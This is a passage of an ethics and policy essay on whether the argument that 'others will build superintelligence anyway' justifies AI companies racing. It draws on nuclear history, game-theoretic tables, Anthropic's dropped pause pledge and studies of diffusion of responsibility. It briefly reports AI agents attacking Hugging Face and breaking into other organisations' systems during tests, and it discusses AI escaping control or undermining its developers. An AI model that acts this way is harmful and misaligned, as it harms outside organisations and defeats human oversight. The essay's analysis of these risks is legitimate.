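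The supporters weren't far wrong, because the American lead was short. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes research in Russian archives which found that by 1950 the Soviet Union had as many ideas for nuclear weapons as the United States, some from spies and some from its own physicists. The Americans set off their first large thermonuclear explosion in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb the following August. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) argues that the Soviet device was really a big boosted fission bomb, and that the Soviets took three years to match the American design.

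It also seems likely that the Soviets would have built the bomb whatever the Americans did. Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas were behind the Soviet designs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness, and pressed on in either case.

It is less clear that the Soviets would have built the hydrogen bomb as soon if the United States had held back. Holloway writes that intelligence about American work first interested the Soviets in the bomb, and that Truman's decision and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 made their effort more urgent. Waiting would also have harmed the United States less than the supporters feared. The Americans took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to their first test. If they had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then worked at the same speed, they would have caught up in about May 1956. The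 Soviets tested their matching design in late 1955, so the Americans would have been behind for about half a year, while still having a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs.

Whether a country could survive being half a year behind on superintelligence is much more controversial. Waiting also works only if the country notices when the other side has gone ahead. Other countries can detect traces of a nuclear test in the air, but a company can finish training an AI model without anyone outside knowing.

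### How close the developers are

Amodei estimates that superintelligence would arrive a few months later if one American company dropped out, and six to 12 months later if all of them did. The delay could be much longer, because companies that are behind may progress more slowly without a leader to follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that AI developers can catch up by training on the answers a competitor's model gives, or by stealing the model itself. They say AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five keeps out a powerful and highly determined state. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to copy. So a company that is six months behind today might need two years to make the same progress without a leader. But it might go faster than before if it could hire the leader's engineers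 and buy its chips.

In 2026 some AI companies paused part of their training, which offers a small test of how rivals react. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek both released new models in August. In late September OpenAI announced another pause, with no fixed end, and within a week Google had announced a new frontier model. After Anthropic's delay in November, OpenAI's leaders called for building to continue.

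None of this suggests that a short pause makes rivals slow down. But the releases are weak evidence, because companies normally finish training a model some time before they release it. OpenAI was also reacting to its own accidents, and it didn't offer to extend its pause if others joined. Nobody has tried the kind of pause that Irving proposes, so nobody knows how rivals would respond.

### What China is after

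Americans who say that China will build superintelligence if they don't are often making a claim about the Chinese government's intentions. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying behind this story comes from technology companies, which have an obvious interest in it. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

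A year earlier, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had listed what they would expect to see in a real race. Governments would be investing heavily in the most advanced models, researchers would no longer move freely between countries, and companies would stop publishing their best models. They thought the world did not yet look like that.

Some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence or something close to it. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has described AGI as the company's aim. The Chinese government's plans have put more emphasis on spreading AI through industry and public services.

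The companies' aims affect the timing more than the government's do. A Chinese company could build superintelligence without anyone in Beijing wanting to dominate the world, as long as the government let it. So even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American developers could also be right that a Chinese company would build it within a year or two of them.

Public statements are weak evidence of whether others will build superintelligence. Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have, and the Soviet Union kept quiet about the hydrogen bomb it was building. Holloway writes that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the first test. As long as training still needs large data centres, a mistake on that scale should be less likely, because data centres that size are easier to spot than a few dozen physicists.

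### Whether a state should race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. They grant advocates of racing four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon; that a state that controls it while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world; that national security depends crucially on who gets that advantage; and that some other state is already racing or probably will.

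Their first reply is that the winner may suffer too. AI could take control because its goals conflict with ours. A small group could use perfectly obedient AI to seize power, or a state falling behind could start a war. Rapid changes could pile up until societies broke down, or people could gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they no longer controlled anything. Better alignment research addresses the worry about conflicting goals. The other dangers also call for laws, treaties and institutions, which take time.

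Racing would also make safety research less useful. A test that shows a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level before more powerful ones replace them. This weakens Amodei's argument that researchers need advanced models to study, because they also need time to study them.

The advantage of building superintelligence first may also be smaller than it looks. If AI capabilities came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might easily overwhelm one at level 15, but not one at level 29. It is hard for a state to get 15 levels ahead of a rival that can steal its models or sabotage its data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself might create a gap that large, but it would also be more likely to escape the control of the state that built it.

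Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the scores a state gives to each result to show how the argument progresses. Higher scores are better, and only their order within a row is meant to matter.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
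| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas and the bottom row is a stag hunt. In the third row, the state still does better by racing unless the rival is certain to hold back, in which case the two choices are equally good. The last change, which adds the gains from cooperation, matters most because it can make holding back the better choice even when the rival might race. Taking the scores literally, the state should then hold back if its rival has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same.

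The argument depends heavily on whether states can cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that estimating how likely this is lies outside the scope of their paper, but they point out that the superpowers managed some cooperation in the Cold War. They suggest inspections, and penalties such as severe economic sanctions for a state that breaks an agreement. They are less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which might slow the rival down but could also start a war.

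In every row, a state whose rival races does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, because they think no state is ever certain of that. They add that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race were likely enough to end in extinction, the score for both states racing would fall below zero, and the state should hold back even if it was sure to lose.

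Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. A country that races could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI. They think war is a danger partly because AI is much harder to count than missiles, so both sides could expect to win. A government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might risk nuclear war to stop it, much as the United States did over missiles in Cuba. They think complacency makes such a war less likely for now, because politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

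### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He argued that the United States needs a healthy lead, because a country that is level with its rivals can't stop to check anything without falling behind. The United States could then, he said, give up part of that lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage, and use its strength to set up an international safety regime.

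The history of the hydrogen bomb gives this argument some support. The Soviets were close to building one, they hid their work, and by Sakharov's account they would not have held back even if the Americans had. China's present attitude may also be a poor guide to what it will do when superintelligence is obviously near. If its leaders take the idea seriously only then, an American government that had given up its lead would have little time to react and little to bargain with.

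Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes too readily that China would let the United States win without starting a war, and that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce an American dictator.

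Aschenbrenner's argument supports having a lead better than it supports going as fast as possible. The United States could also increase its lead by protecting its models from theft and selling fewer advanced chips to China, neither of which brings superintelligence closer. The lead improves safety only if the country is willing to slow down at the end.

A state can also help make superintelligence that others build safer. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research with rivals in the same way, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing it would help even if China were certain to build one, though the most useful alignment methods may also make AI more capable.

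### How the prediction comes true

Suppose three companies are trying to build superintelligence, and each has an independent 30% chance of succeeding by a certain date. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 66%. A fourth company with the same chance decides this is too likely to ignore and joins, raising the overall chance to 76%. A fifth joins for the same reason, raising it to 83%. Each company that joins because it believes others will build superintelligence anyway makes that belief more accurate.

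Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that when one state races to build superintelligence, it gives the other a reason to race and makes mutual restraint look hopeless. If China is not racing now, American speeches about beating China could prompt it to start.

A prediction that came true because people acted on it is still true, though. When a rumour starts a run on a healthy bank, the customers who join the queue are right that the bank will run out of money. A company that enters the AI race in 2026 can likewise be right that its rivals would continue without it.

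### Did the founders who feared AI speed it up?

People who were worried about AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics of the companies often say that these founders created much of the danger they feared. In February 2023 Altman made a similar claim about one of those critics, writing on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

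The technical record is better evidence. In 2020, OpenAI researchers, including several who went on to found Anthropic, showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. They then built GPT-3, which showed everyone else the same thing. Amodei and other safety researchers had also helped develop a way to train AI on human judgments, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT pleasant enough for the public. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

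But there is evidence that much of this would have happened anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017. Google had also built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, but was reluctant to release it. Chips were improving every year, and someone would eventually have tried a much bigger model.

Anthropic says it had an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set one off a few months later by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic's defenders can argue that its restraint made no difference because another company was ready, but critics can reply that OpenAI was also founded to make AI safe.

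The founders probably brought advanced AI forward. A few months or years seems more plausible than decades, given how much Google already had, but that is a guess. Closing the companies now would not get that time back. Anthropic's existence may have helped its rivals advance, and they would keep everything they have learned from it if it closed tomorrow.

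## Whether the more careful developer makes the outcome safer

Even if a careful company's founders sped up the race, the company might still justify staying in it if it is safer than the rivals who would otherwise finish first, and by enough to make up for any further acceleration it causes. This justification fails if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, because then it hardly matters who builds one. It also fails if competition erodes whatever made the company safer.

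### When care makes a difference

In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence, because present methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. People normally solve such problems by trial and error, but in their view a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. They say an AI doesn't simply pick up the preferences of the people around it, so a kind developer's superintelligence would be just as deadly as a cruel developer's.

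Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. Scientists understood the reactor, and the operators caused a disaster by neglecting the manuals for running it safely. More careful operators would have followed the manuals. AI researchers have no such manual, so a careful one can do much less differently. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful developer makes the world safer only if it notices that it can't align a superintelligence and refuses to build one.

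Care also makes little difference if alignment is easy, because careless developers will manage it too. It would still matter who built an AI that obeyed its owner, since the owner might be a dictator. Suppose every developer succeeds if alignment is easy and fails if it is very hard. If the difficulty is in between, a careless developer has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 30% chance. If there is a 40% chance that the difficulty is in between, having the careful developer build superintelligence lowers the risk by 12 percentage points. If that chance is only 5%, it lowers the risk by 1.5 points. In the earlier break-even calculation, the newcomer's system was five points safer than its rivals', so the newcomer could add about 2.1 points of risk by racing and still break even. With an advantage of 1.5 points, it could add only about 0.6.

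A developer that justifies building superintelligence by being more careful than others has to think alignment is moderately difficult. Carlsmith described the most promising plan he knows as either getting lucky or getting the AIs to solve alignment. Luck would help a careless company just as much, so the case for Anthropic depends on it being better than its rivals at getting useful, honest work from AI systems that might be trying to undermine it.

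### What has spread to rivals

Anthropic's best evidence that it makes other companies safer is its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, such as introducing stricter safeguards for a model if it became able to help someone make biological weapons. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first. Some companies also built classifiers like Anthropic's, which automatically block dangerous questions and answers about biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

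This is Anthropic's own account, and the timing fits it. But the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have written one anyway. It is also easier to copy a framework than to follow it when it becomes expensive. Anthropic does say its policy changed its behaviour, because it had to develop better classifiers to meet the stricter standard it put into effect in May 2025. It says it could do this alone at a reasonable cost, but may not be able to do the same for the safeguards that more capable models will need.

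If a careful company makes its rivals equally careful, it loses part of its reason for continuing, because a less careful company would no longer take its place. It can claim credit for the improvement, but to keep using that reason, it would have to show that its rivals would become careless again if it left.

### The pledge to pause

The original policy also required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if "AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls the revision the most significant update to the policy so far.

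One of several reasons Anthropic gives is that it has found it hard to tell whether a model has reached a dangerous level. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing these tests doesn't prove that they are dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This uncertainty also made it harder for Anthropic to persuade other companies and governments to act.

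Another reason is that governments have done less than Anthropic hoped. When it wrote its first policy, Anthropic expected that it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time they were needed. It says governments have instead turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

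Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets itself nonbinding public goals and grades its own progress. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts will review in some circumstances. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because the leading American companies are so close together, that exception might nearly always apply.

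In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has broken its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. Developers that copy Anthropic can also learn from it how to back out of commitments, which is the reverse of the influence it hoped to have.

Anthropic's defenders can say that a policy is not a promise, and that the company always said it would revise this one. But people inside the company seem to have described it more strongly. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's defence of the change, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it couldn't later back out, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the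 policy was binding, and that he should hold the company to it rather than to any vaguer promises about not pushing the frontier.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that Anthropic was ever as careful as its reputation suggests. She thinks it has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as chatbots' errors. She says it is now dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it is open for business. Her account of its motives is a guess, and a company that cared only about business would have had little reason to publish regular reports on how dangerous its products are.

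Uncertainty about dangerous capabilities is a fairly good reason to change the policy, because a rule that depends on a threshold is hard to follow if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But Anthropic responded to the same uncertainty by introducing safeguards as a precaution, and it could have treated pauses the same way.

The difficulty of providing the strongest safeguards is a much worse reason, because the pledge was meant for exactly the case in which Anthropic couldn't provide adequate safeguards. A man who promises not to drive without his glasses is still bound by that promise if he loses them. Anthropic could reply that less careful companies would take over the frontier if it paused alone, but that is the "others will build it" argument, which Anthropic could just as easily have made in 2023, when it made the pledge.

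The change is therefore good evidence that competition can weaken a careful developer's commitments, especially since Anthropic made it before reaching the levels at which the pledge would have been hardest to keep. OpenAI had already allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without them. Neither change proves that a company will never stop. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run even though no pledge required it to. But outsiders now have to rely more on its leaders' judgment to know what it will do at a more dangerous stage.

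### Accidents and grades

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were under growing public scrutiny after a string of hacking incidents by AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026). Models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies say they take safety seriously, but good intentions didn't prevent these accidents.

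But the incidents are weak evidence of which company is safer. A company that tests its models more often and reports what goes wrong will have more incidents on record than one that does neither. A rival with no reported incidents may have avoided them or may not have looked for them.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its July 2025 AI Safety Index, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each got a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI from causing a catastrophe. The grades are more than a year old and depend partly on how much each company publishes. They suggest that Anthropic followed better practices than some of its rivals, but that the companies differed least in their plans for preventing catastrophe, which matter most to Anthropic's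 defence.

### Honest mistakes

A company can be wrong about its effect on the world without being greedy or dishonest. Suppose that ten groups are each thinking of founding a careful AI company, and that each company would in fact raise the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The groups don't know this, so they make independent estimates, which are right on average but have a standard deviation of two points. Each group has about a 31% chance of concluding that its company would lower the risk, so about three of the ten will go ahead, sincerely believing they are making the world safer. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 98%.

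Nick Bostrom and two co-authors called this the unilateralist's curse. Because of it, a group should trust its own favourable estimate less if other well-informed groups have considered the same idea and declined. But if the companies would really do good, some groups would wrongly decide not to found one, and extra caution would lead more groups to make that mistake.

Similarly, people who decide that a company does more harm than good can leave, as Jacob Coxon did, while people who think it does good are more likely to join. After a few years, the staff will mostly approve of the company even if nobody has been dishonest.

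### Mice and money

Self-interest can make these mistakes worse. Economists have tested how people behave when they can expect someone else to do the harm anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) compared people who were pivotal, meaning the outcome depended on their choice, with people who probably weren't. In an experiment described in an earlier version of the paper (Falk and Szech, 2017), 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, each chose whether to let a healthy young mouse live and receive nothing, or have it gassed and receive €10. They had all watched a video of mice dying this way.

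Of the 124 people who each decided alone whether to take money if it meant one mouse would die, 46.0% took it. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others in their group chose. If one member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, including at least one in every group, so all the mice died.

The mice were left over from animal research, and the laboratory would have killed them all if the experiment had not saved some. The researchers told the participants this only afterwards. So the researchers' own defence for gassing the rest was partly that someone else would have killed those mice anyway.

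Falk and Szech explain the difference between the groups and the individuals with a simple model. A person takes the money if

*u* − *p* × *c* > 0,

where *u* is how much they value the €10, *c* is the moral cost they attach to the deaths, and *p* is the probability that their choice decides the outcome. Suppose someone puts the moral cost of killing one mouse at €15 and of killing eight at €60. Alone, *p* is 1, so they refuse. If they are in a group and think there is only a 10% chance that everyone else will refuse, the expected cost falls to €6, and they take the money.

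The participants' beliefs fitted the model. Of the 17 people who expected nobody else in their group to take the money, only one took it. But about 18% of those who thought they had no chance of saving the mice still turned down the €10, perhaps because they accepted a moral constraint against killing.

Every mouse in the groups died more because one member taking the money was enough to kill them all than because people were more selfish in groups. Even if only 46% of members had taken the money, as they did when deciding alone, a group would have had less than a 1% chance of saving its mice. AI developers are in a similar situation if one reckless company can cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. Making each company a little more scrupulous would then help much less than a law that stops all of them.

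The researchers repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. When people decided alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving the charity €15. In groups of eight that decided simultaneously, where one selfish member could cancel the whole donation, 58.3% kept the money. When members took turns and could see earlier choices, 72.1% kept it, though the difference between the two kinds of group might be due to chance. Once one member had kept the money, almost no later member chose to donate. The AI race is more like taking turns, because companies can see that others are already building.

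Experience made the groups more selfish. When everyone made the same choice a second time, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups whose members chose at the same time and by 14.2 points in groups whose members took turns. Among people deciding alone, it rose by less than one point.

### When a norm is clear

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway may be weaker where people agree that an act is wrong. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments comparing how people behaved when someone else could take a selfish action in their place and when nobody could. The 2017 working paper reported that people didn't use the excuse if a social norm classified the selfish action as immoral. If there was no such norm, they were more inclined to be selfish when someone else could do it instead. The published version says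 only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

In a talk on the research, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) said that people with a clear norm behaved as if they cared only about their own conduct, not the final outcome, much as Williams's George might. People without a clear norm seemed to care about the outcome, which they couldn't change.

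In *Morals in multi-unit markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) found that people may recognize a norm but not follow it when others can easily replace them. They set up markets with five buyers and five sellers, in which every trade earned the traders money but cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one version, each person could trade only once per round, so holding back could reduce the total number of trades. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so someone else could easily replace a person who held back. When the gains were tiny, 16% of people tried to trade in the first version and 83% in the second, although they thought trading was about equally inappropriate in both.

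People in the markets that allowed many trades also became too pessimistic about one another's morals. AI developers could easily make the same mistake about their rivals and underestimate the chance that those rivals would join a pause.

Hearing the excuse may encourage people to use it. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed about 2,400 Germans about choices such as whether to fly or take the train, which affected real money and payments to reduce carbon emissions. They told some participants that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In the preliminary results, people who heard excuses like this made more polluting choices, especially about transport and clothing, and believed that more people behaved selfishly. This gives some support to Glover's view that it can be better not to publicise the excuse even when it is correct.

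There is no clear norm against building superintelligence, at least among the people who build it. Engineers at frontier companies can expect high pay and admiration from many colleagues. Campaigners who call them sellouts are trying to create such a norm. Bartling and Özdemir's results give the campaigners some reason to hope that the norm would work. But Ziegler and colleagues' results suggest that many engineers might come to agree with the campaigners and still keep their jobs.

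None of the experiments can show that AI developers are wrong to say that others will build superintelligence anyway. Most people in the mouse experiment who made the same excuse were right. With 58.6% of participants taking the money, any one person had only about a 0.2% chance of deciding whether their group's mice lived. The experiments also test only the weak version of the argument, because nobody could make the mice safer by taking the €10, whereas a careful developer claims to make superintelligence safer by building it. The participants also made private choices about small sums, while developers make public decisions over many years and may be risking their own lives.

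The participants in the charity experiment don't seem to have exaggerated other people's selfishness to justify themselves. The researchers asked 87 people who weren't taking part to predict what the participants would do, and paid them for accuracy. Their predictions were very similar to the participants' own. But the participants were predicting the behaviour of seven strangers, and it is harder to judge objectively whether one's own company is the safest.

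### Twenty billion dollars

The leaders of Anthropic have much more than €10 at stake. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, worth over $1.9 billion, and kept far more. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) cites Forbes calculations that put Amodei's wealth at $19.8 billion at that price. Jack Clark, the head of public benefit, and Chris Olah, who leads research into what happens inside the models, each had about the same by those calculations.

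These are some of the people who would have to recognise that the company's models had become too dangerous to keep developing, and they could lose most of their fortunes by saying so. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He would still have about $4 billion, and if he hopes to do a great deal of good with the money he gives away, he has another reason not to lose it.

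Anthropic's largest shareholders have similar interests. At the listing price, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion and Google's about $149 billion. The company also has to keep growing to justify what investors paid. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI may go public in 2027, and its leaders and investors also stand to gain a great deal from believing that it should keep building.

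A motive to believe something doesn't make it false. A roofer who says you need a new roof will profit if you believe him, but your roof may still be leaking. Critics have motives too. Some have written books predicting disaster, some raise money by warning of it, and some run competing companies. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, we would have to reject almost everything that AI experts say about AI.

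A company's motive to call itself safer than its rivals affects how much we can learn from its saying so. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the company is safer. If it would call itself safer 95% of the time when it is and 90% of the time when it isn't, its claim should raise your estimate only to about 51%. If an independent evaluator would call the company safer 80% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't, hearing this from the evaluator instead should raise your estimate from 50% to 80%.

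A sacrifice by the company, such as pausing because it lacks adequate safeguards, would also be good evidence. Anthropic once said it would pause in that situation.

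## What developers, employees and investors are responsible for

Even if Anthropic was right to drop its pledge because stopping alone would have put everyone in more danger, it would still owe something to the people it endangers. How much it owes depends on whether continuing is justified, merely excused, or neither. If competition merely excuses what it does, it should stop as soon as it can and shouldn't resist anyone who tries to make it stop. If it has neither a justification nor an excuse, it should stop now. Even a company that stops has to decide what happens to its models, chips and staff, and it bears some responsibility if it lets a reckless rival take them. It is hardest to explain what a developer with a genuine lesser-evil justification owes, because it seems to have done nothing wrong.

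### What a justified act leaves owing

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. The hiker was right to do it, but most people think he should pay for the furniture.

A developer that risks other people's lives because it sees no better option is in a similar position to the hiker, and should expect to pay for the damage it does even if it was careful. Amodei asks for less. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says an AI company should have to answer for harm that results from a lack of reasonable care, a standard under which a careful hiker would owe nothing.

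In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), Michael Walzer described a wrong that money can't make up for. A political leader has captured a rebel who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it because many people may otherwise die. Walzer thought the leader could be right to give the order and still be guilty of a serious wrong, and that a good man in his position would know he was guilty.

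A consequentialist may find this confused, because if the order was the best one available, the leader has nothing to feel guilty about, although guilt might usefully make him more reluctant to order torture again. Walzer's defenders can reply that the rebel still has a complaint against the leader, even if the torture saved other people.

But feeling guilty is easy, and a leader could go on ordering torture while feeling terrible about it. Walzer admired the revolutionaries in an Albert Camus play who kill an official and accept that they must die for it. He noticed, though, that politicians seldom face anyone with the authority to punish them for what they have done.

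If superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to receive compensation or an apology. So whatever an AI developer owes for taking that risk, it has to provide beforehand, for example by going more slowly or by letting other people decide whether it may continue.

### Shared responsibility

Responsibility for a joint act doesn't shrink as more people join in, even if a company is only one of several building superintelligence, or an engineer only one of thousands. If ten men beat someone to death, a judge doesn't give each of them a tenth of a murder sentence. Dividing compensation makes more sense, because the victim's family needs to be paid only once. Many courts still let the family collect the full amount from any one of the killers, though, who must then try to recover the others' shares from them.

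In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally join a collective project are accountable for its results, whatever difference each of them makes. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which thousands of Allied airmen took part. The city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind, but Kutz thinks each airman is accountable for the destruction because he intentionally did his part in it.

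If Kutz is right, an engineer who helps build the system is accountable for the risk her company imposes, even if the company could easily have replaced her. It is harder to hold her accountable for the whole race on Kutz's account, because engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic don't intend to build anything together, and each company is trying to beat the other.

Kutz's account also covers many people, because the chief executive, the alignment researcher and perhaps the recruiter all intend to do their part in the company's work. He allows that other people may respond differently to each of them, but his basic test doesn't rank their responsibility.

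### A researcher, her colleague and an investor

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin rank contributors in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their rough formula for how much blame an act of complicity carries, before counting any good it does, is

*R* × *B* × *C* + *R* × *S*.

*B* is the badness of the main wrong, *C* is how much the person contributes to it, and *S* is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* is her responsibility for contributing. It depends on whether she acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing and knows that the main act is wrong. If she knows neither of these things, her *R* is zero and she carries no blame. A person who shares the wrongdoer's purpose carries some blame even if she contributes very little.

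Suppose that a company is wrong to expose everyone to the risk of superintelligence. The table applies the formula to three people, with invented scores. *R* and *C* run from 0 to 1, *S* runs from 0 to 10, and *B* is 10 for all three.

| | *R* | *C* | *S* | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | 0.9 | 0.5 | 6 | 9.9 |
| Alignment researcher at the same company | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 3.6 |
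| Early investor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 4.2 |

Every consideration counts against the capabilities researcher. She could find other well-paid work, she has read her colleagues' estimates of the danger, and her job is to make the models more powerful. She wants the company to build a system that might kill people, although she doesn't want anyone to die.

The alignment researcher knows at least as much, so her *R* is just as high. Her contribution is harder to score because her work may make a catastrophe less likely, but it may also help the company sell its models, as earlier safety research helped OpenAI with ChatGPT. If it does help sales, and her *C* is 0.5, her score rises from 3.6 to 6.3, which is worse than the investor's.

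An investor's responsibility depends on when they invested. An early investor's money may be essential to a company that few others will fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. By contrast, WPXI reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, so someone who bought $10,000 of the new shares supplied about one eight-millionth of the money. But that buyer had less excuse for not knowing the risk, because the company's staff had said publicly two months earlier that AI could kill everyone. An early investor can't undo their contribution by selling their shares, since the company has already spent the money, but they can still use their votes and profits to make the company more cautious.

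Lepora and Goodin think that complicity is sometimes justified. They discuss the aid workers who went to the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Many of the killers had fled there, and they controlled the camps and took some of the aid. Doctors who stayed treated refugees but also helped the killers regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left after a few months, while others stayed longer. An alignment researcher at a company building superintelligence faces the same kind of choice. She may be right to stay if her work does enough good, but she should keep checking whether it still does and try to reduce what she contributes to the rest of the company's work.

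### What the argument commits a developer to

A developer that relies on the "others will build it" argument asks people to accept a risk because of what its rivals will do. If it makes the argument sincerely, it takes on at least four commitments.

1. It must support enforceable limits that would stop its rivals too. Such limits would remove its reason for taking the risk.
2. It must publish its estimates of the risk. The argument depends on a comparison between the danger with the developer and the danger without it, and the people in danger can't check a comparison they haven't seen.
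3. It must say in advance when it would stop. The argument could fail at any time, as the argument for the atomic bomb did when the Germans gave up, and a company that hasn't decided what would change its mind will find it easy to carry on.
4. It must avoid speeding up its rivals. A company can't cite their speed as an excuse while adding to it.

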